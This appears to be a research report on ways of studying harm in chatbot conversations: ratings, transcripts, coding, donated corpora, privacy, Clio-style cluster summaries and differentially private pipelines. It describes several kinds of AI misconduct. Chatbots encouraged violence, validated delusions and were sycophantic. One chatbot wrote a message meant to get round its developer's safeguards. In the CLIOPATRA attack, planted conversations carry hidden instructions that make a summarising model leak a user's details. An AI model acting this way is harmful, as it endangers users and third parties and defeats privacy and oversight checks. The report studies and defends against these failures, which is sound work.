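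People who send ratings also differ from users in general. About 1% of rated conversations in August 2025 showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief, compared with 0.048% of the random sample from that December. The time of year may explain some of the difference, but Anthropic also notes that people are more likely to rate conversations that stand out as very helpful or very bad.

Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of all rated conversations. The rate was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, whether the risk was to the user's beliefs, values or actions. A safety team that read only conversations with a thumbs-down would therefore miss about four-fifths or more of the rated conversations with this potential. Training models to earn more approval could also make the problem worse.

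Users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs gave above-average ratings, as one would expect if they hadn't noticed anything wrong. A low number of complaints therefore doesn't show that this kind of harm is rare. The users' approval doesn't prove that they suffered a harm they failed to notice, because the classifier measured only potential harm. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, so a user may have liked the useful parts, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more challenging reply.

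### What reporting costs in privacy

Reporters often have to identify themselves, and they frequently identify other people too. The Human Line Project's form for second-hand reports asks for a name, the reporter's relationship to the affected person, and that person's age and country. It also asks about events such as arrest, divorce and the loss of child custody. The affected person may not know that the report exists.

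Before sharing the reports with Morrin and colleagues, the project removed information that could identify people directly or indirectly. The researchers received no contact details and have not published the text of the reports. This protects the people involved, but the researchers cannot ask follow-up questions or match the reports to another list for capture-recapture. The organisations that hold the lists could do the matching and give researchers only the totals.

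According to Anthropic, pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down shares the full text of the conversation anonymously. When the man in the invented case pressed thumbs-up on day 9, he would also have shared his notes on when the lights went on across the street. Investigating his neighbour's letter would intrude on his privacy too, because the developer would have to work out which account had sent the complaint and read the man's conversations, even though he had not reported anything himself.

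## Reading raw transcripts

The developer learns from the neighbour's letter that an AI system filed a complaint, but not how the man and the assistant came to send it. Suppose the assistant twice declined to put the neighbours' names on the form, then agreed on the third request, after the man claimed that a police officer had told him to name them. Telemetry would record one submitted form. A reader of the transcripts would see both refusals and the claim that ended them, and could check whether the man had mentioned a police officer before.

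### What only the full text shows

Transcripts keep messages in order, so a reader can tell who raised an idea and how the other responded. In the 19 chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, many users expressed romantic interest in the chatbot. In the three messages after a user did so, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. A count of romantic messages would not show which side tended to follow the other.

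*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) examines who steers ordinary conversations, using 825,000 turns (a turn is one prompt and its reply) from 300 ChatGPT users. In 18.3% of turns the user followed a direction the chatbot had suggested, and in 24.6% the user ignored such a suggestion. The share of conversations in which the user followed at least one suggestion rose from about 11% to almost 50%, mostly after the release of GPT-4o. That share would also rise if conversations became longer, since a longer conversation has room for more suggestions.

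A reader can also see how a safeguard gradually weakens. One of Moore and colleagues' participants asked a chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve the chatbot's personality despite the developer's safeguards. The chatbot wrote one, and the participant pasted it into several conversations, revising it along the way. Someone who read only one of the later conversations would find a strange block of text at the start with no explanation of its purpose.

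Whether a reply is safe can depend on something the user said in an earlier conversation. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, used a language model to rate the safety of ChatGPT's replies in 15,555 real health conversations. The model rated them once with only the last few exchanges as context, and again with a profile of the user drawn from earlier conversations. Adding the profile raised the share of conversations rated high-risk by 13 to 17 percentage points, and about one in four conversations first rated safe were then rated unsafe. Fitness advice was rated harmless without the profile, but became one of the riskiest categories once the user's medical conditions were included. Some of the increase may have come from the rating model itself, which could give higher risk ratings whenever its input lists health problems.

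Full text also lets people check a classifier's labels. Moore and colleagues used a language model to label every message, and it marked 81 as expressing suicidal thoughts and 133 as expressing violent ones. Two of the researchers read all of these and kept 69 of the "suicidal" labels and 82 of the "violent" ones, so more than a third of the "violent" labels were wrong.

The cases that a model missed are among the messages it didn't flag. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) read 500 prompts that their models had labelled as unrelated to digital security or privacy, and found that 48 (9.6%) were related. They had chosen prompts on which two models disagreed, where mistakes were most likely, so the share of missed cases among all unflagged prompts is probably well below 9.6%.

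### From reading to counting

Reading a few conversations gives researchers examples. To count anything, they need to code the sample, which means applying the same set of labels, called a codebook, to every text in it.

Reading transcripts starts with drawing a sample. To find out what people ask chatbots about security and privacy, Kim and colleagues used a vote of three language models to pick 14,727 relevant English prompts from 3.2 million WildChat conversations. Another model sorted these into nine categories, such as account management and online harassment, and the researchers read 50 from each. Of these 450 prompts, 150 asked for general knowledge, 53 for help with defence (for example, whether a shopping app was safe) and 31 for help with an attack or another harmful act.

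Taking 50 from each category gives the researchers enough examples of the rarer ones. But it means that the 31 harmful prompts, or 6.9%, cannot be read as the harmful share of all 14,727. Suppose that one category has 9,000 prompts and another has 1,000, and a researcher reads 50 from each. (These numbers are invented.) If one of the first 50 is harmful and ten of the second 50 are, then 11% of the sample is harmful. To estimate the rate among all 10,000, the researcher has to weight each category by its size:

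0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%.

Kim and colleagues also left out conversations that WildChat marks as toxic, which probably removed some harmful requests. They treated each prompt as a separate question. When they checked 100 conversations, only 10 of the 171 security prompts depended on the surrounding text, so this matters little for a study of what people ask. But it would make a study of refusals unreliable, because a harmless-looking request might be a user's fourth attempt at getting something the chatbot had already refused.

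The next step is to write a codebook. For each code, Moore and colleagues wrote a description and up to 12 examples of messages that did or didn't fit, with reasons. Borderline cases take the most effort. The team revised the codebook many times to separate role-play from statements that users meant. In the man's case, a code for persecutory belief would need to specify whether "Could that van be watching me?" counts, or only "That van is watching me."

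At least two people should then code the same texts without seeing each other's labels. In Kim and colleagues' study, two researchers did this for 1,325 prompts, deciding only whether each one concerned security or privacy, and agreed on 83% before discussing the rest. But when they grouped the 450 prompts into themes, one researcher proposed the groups and the other refined them until both were satisfied, so the study did not measure how often two people working separately would choose the same theme for a prompt.

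Raw agreement can be misleading, because two people who label at random will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used a model to sort health conversations by purpose, and one of them labelled 100 messages without seeing the model's answers. The two agreed on 82%, and chance alone would have produced 17%, so kappa was (0.82 − 0.17) / (1 − 0.17) = 0.78.

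The correction matters most for rare events. In another invented example, two coders read 200 conversations and each marks ten as delusional, but only five of those are the same. They agree on 190 of the 200 conversations, or 95%. Since each coder marks 5% of conversations, they would agree on about 90.5% by chance (0.05² + 0.95²), so kappa is only 0.47.

The coders then discuss their disagreements, revise the codebook and try again. Moore and colleagues went through three rounds, and also compared their labels with those of the language model that would code the full logs. A final test should use texts that weren't used in the revisions, because a codebook can work on the texts used to revise it and fail on new ones. Kim and colleagues set aside 500 prompts for this.

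A single kappa for a whole codebook can hide unreliable codes. In Moore and colleagues' final test, three people coded each of 560 messages. Kappa was 0.61 among the people and 0.57 between the model and the human majority. But for the code covering messages in which the chatbot misrepresents its abilities, kappa was 0.45 among the people and only 0.08 between the model and the majority. The researchers report that conversations tended to continue longer after messages with this code, but this finding relies on labels that barely match human judgement.

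### Where the transcripts come from

A sample can represent only the users who had a chance of being in it, however carefully people code the transcripts. Researchers outside the developers have mostly relied on public corpora, which are collections of conversations anyone can download. One of these, WildChat, comes from a third-party service that runs on OpenAI's models, and its users know their conversations will be shared. Because people reach the service through Hugging Face, a site for AI developers, Kim and colleagues expect its users to be unusually interested in technology.

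*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes two other datasets. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains conversations with 25 models, most of them open-source, from a site where people try out different models. ShareChat contains conversations that users chose to publish through a share link.

These corpora are not interchangeable. *Informal learning emerges in everyday human–LLM interaction* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the same codebook to all three to measure how often users tested, revised or extended ideas instead of just using the chatbot's answer. In conversations about coding, this happened in 5.4% of user messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M, 9.2% in WildChat and 15.2% in ShareChat. The order was the same for writing, at 1.5%, 2.2% and 5.2%. ShareChat's rates may be higher because people are more inclined to publish conversations they put effort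 into. The combined rate of 4.9% is a poor guide to ShareChat, which supplied less than 4% of the messages.

Slow changes are also hard to study in public corpora. Karnam and colleagues report that nearly 95% of WildChat's users had only one conversation. Of 2.6 million users, 837 had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, the minimum they required of their own participants. Even these heavy users averaged 2.6 turns per conversation, compared with 6.0 among the participants.

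Karnam and colleagues got their longer histories through data donation. They recruited people through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, and paid them $5 each to request their ChatGPT history under EU data protection law and upload it. Amani and colleagues later extended the method to Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, for a total of 613 users. Researchers can use this method without asking a developer to take part, as long as the product lets users export their data. Donors wrote most of their messages before they heard of the study, so it can't have influenced those messages, though donors could delete embarrassing conversations before exporting their data.

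The main weakness of donated chats is that many people decline to share them. For *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), researchers selected 2,884 experienced Prolific workers who used ChatGPT, and 767 of them (27%) completed the study and donated their chat history. People who donate can also differ from those who don't. According to *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), users of the companion service Character.AI were more likely to donate their chats if they were single, had used the service for longer or disclosed more about themselves, and less likely if their well-being was high. A study based on such donations could easily overstate loneliness among users. The researchers corrected for this difference statistically, but the correction depends on an accurate model of who chooses to donate.

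Donated transcripts can still offer a lot, as Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study shows. Its 1,252 donors in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan supplied 202,590 conversations along with their age and gender. When the rating model was not given user profiles, it rated between 20.6% (Nigeria) and 26.3% (Pakistan) of health conversations as high-risk. In every country, more than half of the users had received at least one high-risk reply. Each conversation was scored by its worst reply, and each user by their worst conversation, so people who asked more questions had more chances to be counted as having received a high-risk reply.

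A model rather than a clinician assigned the scores, which the researchers present as a measure of risk, not harm. The high-risk share rose with each generation of model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, but people may have brought more difficult questions to the later models. The donors were paid online workers, so the rates can't be generalized to everyone who uses ChatGPT in the four countries. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a study of health privacy, draws on the same 202,590 conversations, and Zaman and Garimella appear to have used the same donors. Agreement among these studies would therefore be weaker confirmation than agreement among studies of separate groups of people.

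Users also share conversations with developers, for example by rating one of Claude's replies. The earlier analysis of ratings showed that these conversations overrepresent strong reactions and leave out most of what people do.

| Source | How a conversation gets in | Whom or what it can speak for |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Someone uses a chatbot that shares its logs | Visitors to that service, most of whom came once |
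| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Someone tries out models on a testing site | People experimenting with mostly open-source models |
| ShareChat | A user publishes a share link | Conversations that users thought worth showing |
| Donated histories | A volunteer, usually paid, exports an account | Active users who accept the terms |
| Logs from people reporting harm | A user or relative hands over the chats | The participants themselves |
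| Releases to the developer | A user rates a reply | Rated conversations on that product |

### What 19 chat logs can establish

Moore and colleagues recruited participants through a survey advertised by the Human Line Project and journalists between September 2025 and January 2026, and used only logs in English. The 19 logs were chosen because they show harm and delusion, so they can't show how common either is.

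Raw transcripts can show how conversations with a chatbot go wrong. Moore and colleagues confirmed 82 messages in which users expressed violent thoughts. They report that the chatbot encouraged or assisted with the violence in 33.3% of these cases and discouraged it in 16.7%. One user wanted to kill staff at an AI company that he believed had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back, then take revenge with her beside him if he still wanted to. This user was real, not simulated, and in some cases journalists had independently confirmed the events that participants described. But the 33.3% applies only to these 82 messages, some of which may have come from the same person.

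Knowing the order of messages is still not enough to say what caused a delusion. The researchers found signs of sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages, but their definition includes summarising what the user has just said, which occurred in 36.3% of chatbot messages and is probably common in harmless conversations too. As with the Vanderbilt patients, there was no comparison group, which here would be similar people who talked to the same chatbots and came to no harm. A researcher with access to a random sample could use the 28 codes to look for the same patterns. Moore and colleagues advise using their labelling tool only for broad statistics or to select messages for people to check.

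### The privacy cost of full text

People regard their chatbot conversations as private. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States, and 82% considered these conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. Respondents rated them as more sensitive than email, yet nearly half had discussed their health with ChatGPT.

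Once transcripts have spread, the damage is hard to undo. ShareGPT, an earlier public dataset, was withdrawn after people found social security numbers and other personal details in it. In August 2025, researchers discovered that Google was listing ChatGPT conversations that users had shared by accident. Some of these conversations contained passport numbers and medical records.

Removing names hides only the most obvious personal details. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study, a script on each donor's computer removed names and email addresses before upload, but the remaining text still contained enough about people's illnesses, finances and families to build the health profiles. These details made the safety ratings more informative but also made the data more sensitive.

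*Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy et al., 2026) measured how much personal information a single conversation reveals. To avoid exposing real people, the researchers took 240 profiles from a national US health survey and had a language model play each person in a chat about their mental health. They instructed it to treat personal information as private and not to volunteer it. A second model then tried to infer 21 attributes, such as age, occupation and use of medication, from the conversation alone. It could recover between 33% and 41% of each profile, and its first guess was right 76.5% of the time.

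The model could infer at least one sensitive mental health attribute in 239 of the 240 conversations, but this is less surprising because all of them were about mental health. Short conversations were not much safer than long ones. A model that has someone's profile in its instructions may reveal more or less than a real person would, but the researchers found a similar amount of disclosure in real counselling transcripts. A person's approximate age, occupation and region could considerably narrow the search for anyone who already suspected who had written a conversation.

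Publishing even short extracts can help someone make that link. Moore and colleagues removed identifying details and will not release the full logs, but their paper quotes individual messages. Some participants had also given their chats to news organisations, so a reader might be able to match a quotation to a news story and learn more about the person than the researchers intended. Li's work on published interviews suggests that a language model with web search could make such matches cheaply.

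Conversations also contain information about people who never agreed to take part. Among the donors in Nigeria, about 11% of women's health conversations concerned a dependant, such as a child, compared with 1% of men's. A mother who consents to donate her own history may also disclose her child's symptoms.

Tran and colleagues tested what would make people more comfortable with sharing chats. They gave each participant 30 short scenarios that varied who received them, for what purpose and under what conditions. Asking for consent, making the data anonymous and removing personal information made sharing seem more acceptable. Whether the recipient was a university, a hospital or a technology company made no detectable difference, so researchers can't assume that people will trust them because they work at a university.

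These protections can conflict. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), another study of donated ChatGPT histories, kept no link between donors and their data. This made it harder to trace a history to its donor, but it also meant that the researchers could not find and delete the history of someone who changed their mind. They told participants this in advance.

The longer an organisation keeps transcripts, the greater the chance that they leak or that a court orders it to hand them over. Karnam and colleagues plan to delete their data within three years of finishing the project. Deletion protects the donors, but it prevents anyone from later checking the researchers' coding against the text.

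## Finding unknown patterns with cluster summaries

Moore and colleagues could study 19 chat logs because users or their families had already come forward. To find problems that nobody has reported, someone would have to go through hundreds of thousands of ordinary conversations. People can't read that many, and trying would expose many users' conversations to strangers. With cluster summaries, a language model reads the conversations, and people see only its descriptions of groups of them.

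### How Clio works

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described the tool that Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights. A run in the 2024 version goes as follows:

1. The researcher writes a question, called a facet, and the tool puts it to every conversation in a sample. A typical facet is "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?"
2. A small, cheap model reads each conversation and answers in at most two sentences. Its instructions tell it to leave out names, places and all other proper nouns. For the man's first conversation, it might write, "The user asked what could cause a knocking sound behind a wall."
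3. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of 768 numbers, which work like coordinates. Answers with similar meanings get similar coordinates.
4. An algorithm called k-means sorts the answers into *k* groups. It picks *k* centres, assigns each answer to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its answers, and repeats this until the groups settle. In a large dataset, *k* can run to thousands.
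5. A larger model reads 50 answers from each group, along with 50 from just outside it, and writes a short name and a two-sentence description that sets the group apart.
6. The tool drops groups that fall below its aggregation threshold for conversations or accounts. Another model then rates each description for privacy from 1 to 5 and removes those that could identify a person or a small group.

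The last stage arranges the groups into a hierarchy, so an analyst can start with a few dozen broad categories and work down to narrower ones. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

The model that writes the descriptions receives only short answers to one question about each conversation, not the conversation itself, so the choice of question decides which conversations are grouped together. If the question is what the user requested, the man's housing complaint is grouped with other housing complaints. If the question is what the user believes about the people around them, the same conversation might be grouped with those of other users who feel watched.

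Tamkin and colleagues tested the tool on 19,476 synthetic chats about 20 known topics, and it placed 94% of them under the right topic. On a second set about harmful subjects, it placed 84% correctly. Claude both wrote and sorted the chats, so they were probably tidier than real ones. Staff also compared 200 real conversations with their machine-written summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate.

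### What it has found

The tool groups conversations by meaning, so nobody has to define a problem beforehand. In one run, Anthropic's safety staff noticed a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the company's rules or would have looked suspicious by itself. The staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were working together to abuse the service, and removed them.

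Anthropic also ran Clio when it couldn't predict what might go wrong, such as after the October 2024 launch of a model that could operate a computer and before that year's US elections. For the elections, a model picked out conversations about US politics, and staff then looked through groups of these for unexpected harms. Anthropic prohibits ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, and this made up most of the election activity that staff removed.

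These searches used a less private version of the tool. For safety work, Anthropic switches off the aggregation threshold and the privacy rating, and a few authorised staff can trace a group back to its accounts and read flagged conversations. The keyword group would probably have been large enough to pass the threshold. But staff also used Clio to find several accounts that were reselling access to Claude, and the threshold might have hidden those. An outside researcher who receives only the descriptions also can't read the conversations to follow up a suspicion.

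A threshold also limits how rare a pattern can be and still appear. Suppose a study samples 250,000 conversations and drops every group smaller than 50 (an invented threshold). A pattern must then make up at least 0.02% of conversations to appear. At the 0.076% rate that Sharma and colleagues found for severe reality distortion potential, the sample would contain about 190 such conversations. They could form their own group, but they could just as easily be scattered among groups about health, religion and relationships. With a threshold of 500, they could not form their own group at all.

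Tamkin and colleagues accept that the tool is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. They also warn that it can't prove that a behaviour is absent, because it may make mistakes and users may disguise what they are doing.

### Google's differentially private pipeline

Clio's privacy depends partly on language models following an instruction to leave out personal details. Google researchers built a similar pipeline with differential privacy to get a guarantee that would hold even if a model ignored its instructions (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *Urania*). Knop and Liu presented it to a wider audience that December.

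The pipeline also turns conversations into coordinates and groups them, but it adds random noise when it chooses the centres of the groups. It also adds noise to each group's size and skips groups that look small after this step. For a sample of conversations in each remaining group, a model picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list of about 200. The pipeline counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts, and passes only the most common keywords to a model that writes the group's description. That model doesn't receive the conversations or their summaries, so it can't copy sentences from them.

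The guarantee applies to each conversation separately, so it is weaker for people with many conversations. Knop and Liu write of limiting "any single user's contributions", but the proof concerns a dataset with one conversation added or removed. For someone with *m* conversations, the limit weakens from e^ε to roughly e^(*m*ε). For the man with 41 conversations, an ε of 1 would in effect become 41, which is no practical protection. Liu and colleagues list protection for whole users as an open problem. The guarantee also covers only the published summaries, not the full conversations that the developer still holds.

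To measure what is lost to the noise, Liu and colleagues ran their private pipeline and a simplified copy of Clio without formal privacy on LMSYS-Chat-1M, then checked how many of the copy's topics the private pipeline kept. In the table, total ε is the sum of the amounts used for choosing centres, group sizes, keyword counts and the keyword list.

| Researchers' label | Total ε | Most that one conversation can change a probability (e^ε) | Topics kept |
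|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Very low privacy | 17 | 24 million times | 72% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 1.2 million times | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 3,000 times | 27% |
| High privacy | 5 | 150 times | 8% |

With no noise, the pipeline kept 91% of the topics. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to 300 at the strongest. Between "very low" and "low" privacy, the number of summaries fell by only 11% but topic coverage fell by 36%, which suggests that certain kinds of conversation disappeared. Liu and colleagues couldn't tell which kinds. The e^ε limits describe worst-case leaks, and actual leaks may be far smaller.

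The surviving descriptions could be vague. In one conversation, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. It fell under "Russian Language Support and Communication" in the non-private version and "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology" in the private one. A language model judge still preferred the private summaries in 62% to 70% of comparisons. Knop and Liu suggest this is because common keywords make summaries more concise. But when the judge scored each summary separately from 1 to 5, both versions averaged below 1.4, so the preference may only mean that one poor summary read better than another.

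Liu and colleagues also tested for leaks by running both pipelines on 100 synthetic chats, sometimes including one sensitive medical chat, and trying to tell from the summaries whether it was there. They scored 0.53 on the private pipeline and 0.58 on the other, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Knop and Liu call this evidence of "significantly stronger protection", but the gap could easily be chance. Each score comes from 200 runs, half of them with the sensitive chat, which gives a standard error of about 0.04 if the runs were independent. The private pipeline also ran at an ε of 21, where the formal guarantee allows a probability to change by a factor of over a billion.

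The keyword list may limit discovery more than the noise does. A summary can't accurately describe a group of people who think they are being watched unless the list includes a word such as "surveillance", and a list of 200 common words is unlikely to name a problem that nobody has noticed yet. According to *SHIP* (2026), which proposes another differentially private method, earlier work has mostly released counts for one attribute at a time. Such counts could show how many users were distressed and how many discussed their neighbours, but not how many were in both groups.

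Broad groups are enough for some purposes, such as studying general trends in image requests, which doesn't require finding rare cases. Google restricts access to users' images especially tightly. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) reports that the company has applied the pipeline to real conversations in which people asked its Nano Banana tool to create or edit images.

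### Why group sizes are poor counts

In its August 2026 guidance for researchers using its tool, Anthropic strongly advises against using the size of a group to conclude how often the assistant does something. An example would be reporting that the assistant encourages users' suspicions 1% of the time because 2,500 of 250,000 conversations fall into a group called "Encourage users' suspicions of neighbours".

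One reason is that a question can force the model to invent problems. In a made-up example, a researcher asks "What did the assistant do wrong?" about each of 10,000 conversations, and the assistant did something seriously wrong in 200 of them. The question doesn't allow for the answer "nothing", so the model finds some fault with the other 9,800 as well. If it labels the assistant a little too agreeable in 2,400 of those, the results will include a large group about sycophancy. In Anthropic's own example, a model asked about users' attitudes to running might answer that someone who wanted book recommendations dislikes running because they prefer to sit still. Anthropic withheld all the results of one question from a group of outside researchers because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading descriptions.

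Descriptions also tend to make usage sound more harmful than it is. In the prompts for naming groups, names that clearly describe harmful behaviour are "slightly preferred". This makes sense for a safety team that would rather check a false alarm than miss an attack, but it distorts research. According to Anthropic, ordinary legal guidance can be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice", and a correct answer given without hedging can be labelled "overconfidence". The bias can also enter before grouping. When Tamkin and colleagues checked summaries of long conversations, they found that the model sometimes left out some of the user's requests and usually kept the more harmful ones.

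The groups are unstable. Conversations rarely fall into natural clusters, so k-means draws somewhat arbitrary boundaries, which will differ between two runs on the same data. If the model words its answers in several ways, one behaviour can split into several groups. The tool may also merge small groups that have little in common to get them over the threshold. A group may therefore grow from 300 conversations to 400 between two studies without any change in what users did.

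The tool puts each conversation in only one group, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude's consumer app cover more than one topic. If the man asks for a stew recipe and then describes the van outside, the tool may count the conversation only under cooking.

Tamkin and colleagues found that about 3% of the conversations in a group didn't clearly belong there. This error rate is low, but it covers only conversations wrongly included in a group. A researcher counting a rare behaviour also needs to know how many relevant conversations were placed elsewhere. The synthetic test measured this for 20 broad topics, but not for narrow groups such as conversations with people who suspect their neighbours.

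The accuracy figures also apply only to questions about a conversation's topic. Nobody validated questions about how the assistant behaved or how the user felt, and Anthropic asks researchers not to cite the published figures for those. In the nearest test, the model and human reviewers rated how worrying 200 conversations were, from 1 to 5. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84, so they put the conversations in much the same order, but the model could still have rated far too many as worrying.

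### What the groups in *Who's in Charge?* can support

Sharma and colleagues avoided some of these problems by taking their main rates from the models' ratings of each conversation. They used Clio to see what kinds of behaviour those ratings covered. According to one description, users asked for romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, and the assistant wrote out each message in full and told them when to send it. In other groups, the assistant answered stories of persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED", or declared that someone in the user's life was "toxic" or "narcissistic".

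These descriptions show what a distorting conversation looks like, which a rate of 0.076% does not. A developer could write a test from them, and a researcher with transcripts would know what to search for. But they are a model's interpretations, and the researchers lightly edited the published examples. A description that says users "consistently" did something may also overstate the pattern, because in Clio's original design the model writes each description from only 50 short answers.

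It is much riskier to use the sizes of such groups to estimate how much distortion each mechanism causes. In an invented example, the assistant distorts a user's beliefs in 1,000 conversations. In 300 of them it only validates a false belief, in 200 it only makes up facts, and in 500 it does both. The tool must assign each conversation to one group, and it puts 400 of those 500 under validation and 100 under made-up facts. The groups then contain 700 and 300 conversations, so validation looks more than twice as common as made-up facts, when validation actually occurred in 80% of the conversations and made-up facts in 70%.

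These shares describe how one run grouped the conversations, and they depend on judgements of behaviour that nobody has checked for accuracy. If one group were several times the size of another in repeated runs, a developer could reasonably investigate the larger group's mechanism first. But the developer could not claim that fixing a mechanism with a 70% share would prevent 70% of the harm. In the example, even a perfect fix for validation would leave 700 conversations with made-up facts.

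### Asking better questions

Anthropic recommends letting the model give an answer such as "nothing notable" or "n/a" when there is nothing to report. In the 10,000-conversation example, the researcher could ask, "Did the assistant do anything seriously wrong? If so, describe it; if not, answer 'nothing notable'." Most of the 9,800 harmless conversations should then form their own group. But this leaves the model to judge what is notable, so it may still report minor faults.

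For rare problems, a researcher can also filter the sample with a separate classifier and group only the conversations it flags. If 190 of 250,000 conversations involve delusions and the classifier finds 150 of them, those 150 are no longer grouped alongside thousands of requests for code. But the classifier needs a definition of the problem, and the groups will leave out any form of the problem that the definition doesn't cover. Tamkin and colleagues reported, for example, that Anthropic's safety classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text.

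For counting, Anthropic recommends questions with fixed answers. The tool adds up the answers without embedding or grouping anything. A researcher studying cases like the man's might ask, "Does the user say that someone is watching or persecuting them?", with the options "yes", "no" and "unclear". The researcher could also ask whether the assistant agreed, questioned the belief or did neither. Because each question gets its own answer, a conversation can count towards several categories. People still need to check a sample of the answers against the text.

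These methods work best in sequence. For example, an open question about one sample might turn up an unexpected group of people who feel watched. The researcher would use the group's description to write fixed questions, count the answers in a new sample, and then cluster the "yes" conversations to see how they differ.

### Anthropic's threat model

A threat model sets out what an attacker might want, know and be able to do. Anthropic published one for the results it shares with outside researchers. It lists four harms: linking an identifiable person to their use of Claude, learning a sensitive fact about such a person, learning a sensitive fact about the members of a small group, and linking an organisation to something it has not made public. An attacker could do serious harm without singling out one person, for example by narrowing the search to 20 people who want to leave their partners.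 Narrowing it to 20 people who like swimming would matter little.

In its threat model, Anthropic assumes that the attacker has all the published results, knows how the tool works, and can use public records, social media and the best available AI models. This attacker is based on the "motivated intruder" that the UK's data protection regulator uses to test whether data is anonymous. The threat model does not cover Anthropic's own use of the tool or its handling of user data in general, so it is no evidence that privacy is protected in safety searches whose results staff can trace back to accounts.

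Anthropic does not treat unflattering findings as privacy harms. If a cluster shows that many users want advice on cheating on their partners, the company considers that a research result. A rule allowing it to withhold such findings on privacy grounds would make the tool far less useful to outsiders.

Before publishing the results of its pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London the results, the threat model and $1,000 of Claude credits. The specialists had two weeks to identify users or cause any of the listed harms, and they could do neither. They did link one group, with high confidence, to a popular open-source software project, because the group's description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. They couldn't connect the project to any particular user, so Anthropic did not count this as a violation. It still plans to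 raise its minimum group sizes substantially and change how the tool writes descriptions. Larger minimums would protect users better but also hide more of the rare patterns that safety researchers look for.

The specialists' failure is good evidence that an outsider would struggle to identify people from that release. It is weaker evidence about future studies, in which researchers may ask more sensitive questions.

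Small counts are a separate weakness, because a reader can sometimes recover a suppressed count by subtraction, as in the earlier example of the 100 conversations sorted by frustration. This works when a question sorts every conversation into fixed categories, which is also the kind of question that gives the best counts. Suppose subtraction reveals one severely distressed user among the people who complained to housing authorities. The neighbour named in the man's complaint might suspect that he is that user, but she can't know whether his conversation was in the sample. Merging "mild" and "severe" distress into one category would remove that clue, but it would also hide the case a safety researcher most wants to know about.

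### Planted conversations

The Imperial specialists worked only from published results, while Annamalai and colleagues studied an attacker who also feeds conversations into the system. In their attack, CLIOPATRA, the attacker already knows a few facts about someone and plants many conversations that resemble that person's. If the tool groups them together, the group passes the minimum size even though it contains only one real user. The planted text also contains hidden instructions for the summarising model to reveal that user's details.

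The researchers added 100 synthetic medical chats to samples of 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and attacked one chat at a time. The attacker knew the user's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the disease. Guessing from those facts alone would have been right 22% of the time. The most cautious version of the attack gave an answer only when a group description contained one. When Clio ran on Qwen, a family of open models, this version correctly extracted the disease from about 65% of the chats. When Clio ran on Claude models, as the real system does, the attack extracted the disease from 17% of the chats, and every answer it gave was correct.

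In a later experiment in which the attacker knew five symptoms, the researchers extracted diseases from 163 groups across four families of models. Clio's automatic privacy-rating model would have removed none of these groups. It gave more than half of the descriptions the top score, on the grounds that they contained no names or places. This weakens an earlier result from Tamkin and colleagues, who used a similar rating model to check 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final descriptions.

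Anthropic considers it possible but impractical for an attacker to plant conversations in the data. It publishes the dates of a study's sample only afterwards, so an attacker would not know when to act or what question the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to be selected by random sampling and get past human reviewers.

Sampling is a serious obstacle to the attack. Suppose a study draws 250,000 conversations from a hypothetical 100 million, so that each has a 1 in 400 chance of selection. The attacker would need to submit about 20,000 conversations to get 49 into the sample, and the target's own conversation would still have only a 1 in 400 chance of being included. Even if it were included, the attack would probably fail. When Annamalai and colleagues increased the number of chats to 100,000, the attack succeeded against only 2% of targets with Claude models,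 although the attacker knew five symptoms. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the attack about a 1 in 20,000 chance of succeeding against any particular person.

Annamalai and colleagues reply that Anthropic's defence then depends mainly on how hard it is to submit enough conversations, and that malicious actors reportedly send that many already. They also argue that outside researchers and their acquaintances may know a study's design in advance. This objection is fair because outside researchers write the questions themselves. In one pilot study, Anthropic also chose dates on either side of a model release, so someone who knew the plan could have guessed roughly when to act. Human reviewers might notice a strange group, but Annamalai and colleagues also built a version of the attack that hides the disease in a harmless-looking description, though they did not test it on human reviewers.

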